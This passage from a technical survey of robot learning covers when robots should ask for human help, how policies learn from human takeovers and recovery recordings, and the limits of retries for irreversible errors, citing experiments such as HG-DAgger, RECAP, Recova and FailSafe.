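Averaging hurts performance most on the long tasks of LIBERO-10, as expected from the argument. But part of the gain may come from run length, because failed runs last until the time limit and so contain more windows and more chances of a high maximum. The learned weights also depend partly on the tasks; weights from LIBERO-Spatial gave 0.72 on LIBERO-10. The result is still a ranking, and would need Platt scaling or a similar method to be read as a probability.

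### From uncertainty to a request for help

A robot with a calibrated probability of success can calculate when to ask for help. Suppose a failure wastes five minutes, and help takes one minute and always works. The robot should then ask when its chance of failure is above 20%. If it reports 90% confidence when its real chance of success is 70%, it will carry on and lose 1.5 minutes on average, when asking would have taken one. If a person can help with a fixed share of runs, however, the robot's confidence only needs to rank the runs well by their chance of failure.

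KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, influenced how robots ask for help. A language model lists several possible next steps for the robot and gives each a probability, and the robot keeps those above a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the steps the robot keeps include a correct one at a chosen rate. If only one step remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks for help. If there are two cups on the table and someone says "bring me the cup", the model might give 55% to bringing one and 40% to bringing the other. Both are above a threshold of 20%, so the robot would ask which cup to bring.

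ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2021, decides when a person should take over the controls. Its novelty test measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble. Its risk test uses a learned estimate of the chance of success, the same value function that Francis-Meretzki and colleagues estimate. The robot calls for help if novelty or risk exceeds its threshold, and the engineer sets the thresholds according to how often a person is available.

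No single method has replaced these two, but newer ones adapt the same ideas to VLAs. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a network on the sequence of token uncertainties to decide when a VLA should ask for help. Training on detailed labels produced the most reliable requests, and conformal prediction served mainly as a baseline. A 2026 method by Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, which Zollo and Zemel describe, chooses between acting, asking a question and requesting a takeover. The robot can then ask which cup the person meant, for example, but request a takeover if it can't grip a glass. For exploration tasks, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a policy that adjusts its requests to the robot's progress and the results of earlier interventions.

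A robot can also respond to uncertainty without asking a person for help. *SCALE* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) makes a VLA spread its visual attention more widely and vary its actions more when its token probabilities indicate uncertainty.

Huang and colleagues tested requests for help on 300 LIBERO-Goal runs, with a stronger policy standing in for a human helper. When VLAConf's confidence was low, the stronger policy took over for up to four action chunks. Success rose from 88.7% without help to 94.7% with help in 10% of runs. Random requests in 9% of runs gave 89.7%, so the timing mattered. With help in 30% of runs, success was only 92.0%, perhaps because some handovers disrupted runs that were going well. The software chose which runs should get help by comparing complete recordings, which a robot can't do during a run.

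## Do corrections and recovery trajectories teach robots to recover?

When a person takes over from a struggling robot, the log records an example of how to recover. In several experiments from 2026, training on such examples raised success rates considerably. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the corrections themselves, because a team that collects them also gets more data overall, recorded on its own robot and in situations its policy actually reaches.

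### Four ways to learn from a takeover

**HG-DAgger**, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a version of DAgger in which a person watches the robot and decides when to intervene. Engineers add the person's actions to the demonstrations and retrain the policy on both by behavioural cloning, leaving out the policy's own actions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AGIBOT's two-armed G2 robots. The team accepts a one-second action chunk only if the person controlled every step of it. In the cup episode, where the person had control from 6 to 11 seconds, the usable chunks start between 6 and 10 seconds. The team also skips the first few of these, because operators may hesitate or move abruptly just after taking over.

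**Sirius**, which Huihan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps some of the policy's actions but weights every step by who was in control. Each step belongs to a class c: demonstration, takeover, the moments just before a takeover, or other policy steps. Its weight is

w = P*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the share of that class in the data and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. Takeovers get half of the total, the moments before them get nothing, demonstrations keep their original share, and other policy steps get the rest. Suppose the data consist of 40% demonstrations, 10% takeovers, 5% moments before takeovers and 45% other policy steps. A takeover step then has a weight of 5, a demonstration step 1 and an ordinary policy step 0.22.

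**RLIF**, which Jianlan Luo and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need good corrections. It uses reinforcement learning with a reward of −1 when a takeover begins and 0 at every other step. The policy learns to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ is slightly below 1, so it learns to avoid takeovers or at least delay them. Part of the penalty also reaches earlier mistakes. With γ = 0.99 and 20 steps per second, the takeover at 6 seconds costs the missed grasp at 4 seconds 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. A clumsy operator can still teach the robot this way by stepping in at the right moments, but an overcautious one would teach it to avoid harmless situations.

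**RECAP** is the method behind π*0.6. Amin and colleagues start from their network that estimates how many steps remain until success. If V is minus that estimate, the advantage of the actions over the next N steps is

A = V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ) − N.

If 100 steps remained and only 40 remain after the robot takes 50, A is −40 + 100 − 50 = 10, so the robot did better than expected. Software tags an action as positive if A is above a threshold for the task and as negative otherwise, but it always tags human corrections as positive. The policy trains on all the data with the tag as an extra input, and engineers then run it with the tag set to positive. This lets the policy learn from bad actions without copying them. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the jobs finished per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

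The four methods would use the cup episode as follows:

| Method | Approach, 0–4 s | Missed grasp and lift, 4–6 s | Person's actions, 6–11 s | Placing the cup, 11–16 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Ignored | Ignored | Imitated | Ignored |
| Sirius | Low weight | No weight close to the takeover | High weight | Low weight |
| RLIF | Reward 0 | Penalty at 6 s | Reward 0 | Reward 0 |
| RECAP | Tag depends on progress | Probably negative | Positive | Tag depends on progress |

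### Do policies learn the mistake as well?

The seconds before a takeover usually contain the error that made the person step in, plus the time the person took to react. A policy trained to imitate those seconds may learn to make the error. Removing a fixed period before every takeover is a crude fix. In the cup episode, removing one second would leave the missed grasp in the training data, while removing six would also discard a good approach to the cup.

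In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of using recovery recordings. To make these recordings, operators deliberately steered a two-armed robot into a bad situation and then out again. The table shows success at folding a towel, and each number comes from ten trials. In each disturbed trial, a person interfered once, for example by moving an object or making it slip.

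| Training data | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 40% | 20% |
| Plus whole recovery recordings | 0% | – |
| Plus only the corrective part of each recording | 40% | 20% |
| Four times as much recovery data, no quality labels | 20% | 20% |
| The same data with quality labels | 70% | 70% |

The quality labels run from 0 to 1. Successful runs and corrective movements get 1, and the movements that led to the error get 0. Failed runs without a recovery get

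v = V(1 − t/T)³,

where V measures how closely the run resembles successful ones, t is the time and T is the length of the run. Halfway through, the label has fallen to an eighth of V. A failed run can thus contribute its approach to the towel without contributing the final fumble. As with RECAP's tags, the label is an input to the policy, and the robot always runs with it set to 1.

The drop from four successes to none could be due to chance, because there were so few trials. The effect of the quality labels is more certain, because the two policies had the same data and training budget, yet one succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the other in 4. Still, the labels only partly separate good behaviour from bad. When Liufu and colleagues set the label to 0, the robot folded the towel in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 22 when they set it to 1.

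The labels also needed plenty of data to help. With the original 50 recovery recordings per task, the full method succeeded in 30.0% of disturbed trials across four tasks. A policy trained on demonstrations and only the corrective parts of the recordings did at least as well, at 37.5%.

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-UMI*, found that keeping the policy's actions can help. They began with recordings of people folding boxes and hanging up jackets, made with instrumented grippers and a headset but no robot. They trained a policy on these, had an operator correct it on a real robot, and collected 60 successful corrected runs per task in each of two rounds. The figures below are average task progress, which gives partial credit for completed stages:

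| Training data | Before corrections | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings plus whole corrected runs | 6.8% | 50.7% | 79.8% |
| Human recordings plus the corrections alone | 6.8% | 47.3% | 69.8% |
| Whole corrected runs alone | – | – | 73.4% |

The whole runs gave better results than the corrections alone, even though they include the errors that led to the takeovers. One likely reason is that the human recordings contained no robot data, so even the stretches the policy controlled showed how the real arms and cameras behave. The runs also all ended in success, and the operators corrected errors that came up naturally instead of staging them, so most of the policy's actions were probably good. In the towel recordings, by contrast, someone steered the robot into trouble every time.

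These results suggest that it's better to use the data from the policy's own actions without treating all of it as good. Sirius and RECAP both do this. Liu, Tao and colleagues didn't test such an approach, so we don't know whether removing only the errors would have raised their 79.8% further.

### Learning from a fleet's own successes

Corrections still require a person to watch each robot closely. Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, AGIBOT and Infinigence AI used them only as a starting point. They fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations, improved it with corrections using HG-DAgger, and then let up to 96 robots learn from their own attempts. Average success over five tasks rose from 36.3% to 81.0% with HG-DAgger, and to 97.3% after the robots' own attempts. They tested each policy 120 times per task, on two robots that had supplied no training data.

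| Task | Robots in the last stage | After HG-DAgger | After learning from own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

In the last stage, people no longer corrected the robots, but they reset the scene and labelled each run as a success or failure. The policy imitates only successful runs, and failed ones determine which parts it practises most:

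1. Software takes up to three seconds of a failed run, ending a third of a second before the recording stops.
2. It compares the images and joint angles with those in successful runs and picks the ten most similar stretches. It adds a second before and after each.
3. It multiplies the priority of every stored action chunk by 0.88 and adds up to 1 for chunks inside those stretches.
4. The policy trains on chunks in proportion to their priority.

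New chunks start with a priority of 0.5, and the priority of a chunk that matches every new failure approaches 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3. If the robot keeps dropping the charger, the policy therefore trains more on successful handovers of the charger. The method doesn't need the exact time of the error, but it assumes the error happened near the end of the run. If an operator ended a run only after the robot had stood idle for several seconds, the software would search for successful runs that resemble the idling.

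The team tested this selection by training on phone packing with 16 robots, and the policy's success rate rose from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the policy trained on all successful chunks equally often, the rate fell to 64.2%, so training a policy on its own successes can make it worse. A successful run can contain missed grasps and awkward detours, and the policy may have learned those too, although Yu and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Without the extra second on either side, the success rate was 57.5%, so the policy seems to need the movements that lead into and out of the difficult part.

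On the three hardest tasks, HG-DAgger with one robot could make the policy worse, perhaps because the policy overfitted to that robot and one operator's habits. Adding robots improved the results at first, but they then levelled off on two of these tasks and declined on stool assembly. The team suggests that operators could not monitor so many robots well enough, which is plausible but unproven.

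Yu and colleagues also ran a version of RECAP, which scored an average of 11.5 points lower than their own method. On phone packing it scored 75.0%, slightly below the policy it started from. Another partial version of RECAP did better in tests by Liufu and colleagues, roughly matching their own method when both had the same amount of recovery data. Neither team ran the original's repeated rounds of practice and retraining, so these comparisons are weak evidence of how well RECAP works as Physical Intelligence uses it.

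### Would more ordinary demonstrations do as well?

None of these experiments compared corrections with ordinary demonstrations recorded in the same number of operator hours, so some of the gains from corrections may come from simply having more data.

The Pixel-UMI results show how hard it is to separate the benefit of corrections from the benefit of robot data. A policy trained on 393 recordings of people folding a box and 261 of people hanging a jacket made almost no progress on the tasks. Adding 60 corrected runs per task raised progress by 44 points. But these runs were also the first data from the robot itself, so 60 ordinary robot demonstrations might have helped about as much. According to Liu, Tao and colleagues, those would have been harder to collect, because the operator would have had to steer the whole robot through the task without help from a policy.

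Hu and colleagues come closer to comparing effort. They report that their protocol of collecting recovery and correction segments outperformed earlier systems with a tenth of the data collection time. The difference is large, but the earlier results came from other teams with different robots and operators.

The fleet study replaced recording demonstrations with labelling and resetting robot runs. Its 96 robots were in use for about 660 robot-hours in total, and each produced a labelled run roughly every four minutes, so people had to label and reset nearly 10,000 runs. Recording 10,000 demonstrations would have taken more skill, and many would have been useless under the study's strict rules, since human operators succeeded in only about 81% of their own attempts. Even so, improving a policy this way took a lot of human work.

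Once a policy does most of a task correctly, corrections probably help more than ordinary demonstrations. Takeovers happen where the policy still fails, while ordinary demonstrations mostly repeat what it can already do, as in the kart-racing experiment with DAgger. For a policy that can barely begin the task, demonstrations are probably more useful. A fair test would also need a third group that records demonstrations from awkward starting positions, such as a cup lying on its side. These demonstrations effectively show recoveries, and people can record them without waiting for the policy to fail.

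### Separate policies for the task and the recovery

A robot can also use a separate policy for recovery. In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained one π0.5 policy for each task and another to correct problems in the scene. The recovery policy takes instructions such as "push the stuck ring down".

Much of the preparation happens in simulation. A coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) uses recordings to rebuild the robot's workstation in the MuJoCo simulator. It attempts the task there, works out why attempts fail, and develops recovery skills, 25 in total for four tasks. Runs of these skills provide the first training data for the recovery policy.

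On the real robot, Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general model from Google, watches through four cameras:

1. Every 10 seconds it judges whether the task policy needs help. If the policy has stalled but the scene is intact, a person demonstrates the task.
2. If something is out of place, the model names a recovery instruction, and the recovery policy has up to 50 seconds to carry it out.
3. The model compares the scene with the images from the start. If the scene is workable again, the arms return to their home position and the task policy makes a new attempt.
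4. If the recovery policy doesn't know the instruction or doesn't succeed, a person demonstrates the recovery.

After each round, the system adds successful runs and task demonstrations to the task policy's training data. It adds recovery demonstrations and confirmed recoveries to the recovery policy's training data. It logs failed stretches but doesn't train on them, so neither policy can learn the errors directly.

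The team then ran 20 trials per task with each version of the system:

| Version | Pencil box | Stacking rings | Drawing a tile | Discarding a tile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task policy | 20% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 23.8% |
| After corrective training | 70% | 75% | 85% | 80% | 77.5% |
| With recovery skills as well | 85% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |

Corrective training made by far the biggest difference. The recovery skills added eight successes in 80 trials. If they had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about one time in ten. But success rose on all four tasks. It rose most on the two where a single misplaced ring or pencil blocks every later step, which is where one would expect recovery to help.

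People also had to help less often. During data collection for drawing a mahjong tile, they took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. Seven episodes are too few to rule out a true takeover rate as high as 35%. The task policy finished only six of the seven by itself. Recova ends an episode when a recovery succeeds and counts the next attempt separately, so something may still have gone wrong in an episode without a takeover.

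In simulation, Liu, Cheng and colleagues added recovery programs to MolmoAct2, another VLA. In six LIBERO-PRO settings with moved objects or changed tasks, which most policies handle badly, the system averaged 78.8%, compared with a published score of 33.5% for MolmoAct2 alone. However, the programs could take over after the policy had used up its time, and a run counted as a success even if a program finished the task. The score therefore measures the policy and the programs together, with extra time, and doesn't show that the policy learned to recover.

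### When trying again is enough

Retrying takes much less preparation than building recovery skills, but the robot first has to notice that it failed. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gripper that closes without grasping anything while its controller reports that the movement went as planned. The software adds a verifier that checks the evidence after each attempt and returns success, failure or replan. The software also writes the lessons into text files that a planning model can read before the next attempt, so the policy doesn't need retraining. The paper reports gains for several VLAs on LIBERO, CALVIN and RoboCasa365.

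How much a retry adds depends on the state in which the first attempt leaves the scene. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p and a retry after a failure succeeds with probability q, the total is

p + (1 − p)q.

With p = 0.75 and a retry that is just as likely to work (q = 0.75), success rises to about 94%. That is realistic if the robot missed the cup by chance and the cup hasn't moved. If the policy misjudges where the cup is, it will probably miss again in the same way, and q is close to zero. The failed attempt may also have knocked the cup over. OpenVLA-OFT's best success rate from failure states is 32.6%. At that rate, a retry would add only 1.6 percentage points for a policy that normally succeeds in 95% of runs.

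Retries should therefore help most when failures are frequent and leave the scene mostly unchanged. On CALVIN, a successful retry can also give the robot a chance to complete the later steps in the chain.

### Making errors and corrections in pairs

Real corrections are slow to collect, so two teams generate errors together with the movements that fix them. *FailSafe* does this in the ManiSkill simulator, where a motion planner moves the arm through a series of poses.

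1. Software shifts or rotates one pose, or makes the arm stand still for a while. If the task then fails, the software records the run.
2. It picks a pose from the faulty movement and a pose from the correct one. The difference between them is the candidate correction.
3. It replays the task, sending the arm to the faulty pose, then to the correct one, and then through the rest of the plan. It keeps the pair only if the robot now completes the task.

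This produced about 131,000 pairs from three tasks with cubes. The team used them to fine-tune a vision-language model, which checks the robot every ten steps and moves the arm itself when it detects a failure:

| Policy | Alone | With the FailSafe model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 14.7% | 37.3% |
| π0-FAST | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.7% | 98.7% |

Every task score is a multiple of 4%, which suggests 25 runs per task. The gain for π0-FAST would then be only three runs in 75, but the gain for OpenVLA is too large to be chance. The model also raised OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate from 53.3% to 70.7% on objects that were missing from FailSafe's data. Many of its corrections were small nudges to an arm that had frozen or drifted, so these results show that it can put the arm back on course, but not that it can repair a scene the robot has disturbed.

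*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes Dream2Fix, a system that creates failures from successful recordings of real robots instead of using a simulator. It changes the actions around the moment when the gripper opens or closes, so that the gripper may close late, close too weakly, stay open or be in the wrong place. A world model then generates a video of what would have happened. Dream2Fix derives the correction from the change, for example "move two steps in −x and three in +y".

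Generated videos can be wrong, so four checks filter them. A vision-language model judges whether the attempt fails and looks realistic. One network checks that the visible motion matches the commands, and another rejects movements that would exceed the robot's joint limits. The last check tracks points through the video to catch objects that flicker or change shape. More than 120,000 pairs remained after filtering. A model trained on them gave the right correction in 81.3% of cases, compared with 19.7% for earlier methods. Without further training, it recovered from 46% of failures on real robots.

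Dream2Fix has realistic images, but none of its four checks carries out the correction to see whether the task then succeeds. FailSafe does run that test, but in a simulator whose images and contacts are less realistic. The gap between 81.3% and 46% suggests that naming the right correction is not enough for the task to succeed, although the two figures come from different tests.

### Errors that cannot be undone

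All these methods assume that errors are reversible, meaning that the robot can still finish the task afterwards. Whether an error is reversible depends on the surroundings as well as the error itself. A robot can make up for spilled water if it has a cloth and more water. If it shatters a cup, it may still be able to set the table with another from the cupboard, but the owner has lost a cup.

Nearly all the recoveries described here involve reversible errors, such as a missed grasp, a ring caught on its peg, a fallen tile, or an arm a few centimetres off course. Liufu and colleagues included pouring water, but they too studied disturbances after which the robot could still continue. The reported success rates don't measure how often a policy would break something. Practising in simulation doesn't by itself measure this either, because a cup in an ordinary physics simulator won't shatter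 however hard the robot drops it.

To learn to avoid an irreversible error, a robot needs data from before the damage. If a person takes over when a full glass starts to tilt and sets it upright, HG-DAgger can teach the policy to do the same, but a correction that starts after the glass has fallen teaches the robot to clean up. RLIF can discourage the movement that made the person step in, and RECAP can do so if someone labels the run as a failure. A method that learns only from final success may not penalize a broken glass if the robot still finishes the job, so breakage needs its own label and penalty.

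Timing matters just as much at run time. Recova checks for problems every 10 seconds, and an answer typically takes another 4.5 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a stuck ring, but a tilting glass can fall before the answer arrives. Retrying can also make a reversible error irreversible, if each missed grasp pushes the cup closer to the edge of the table. A robot that handles fragile things therefore needs a limit on retries and a fast monitor that can stop the arm, however good its recovery skills are.
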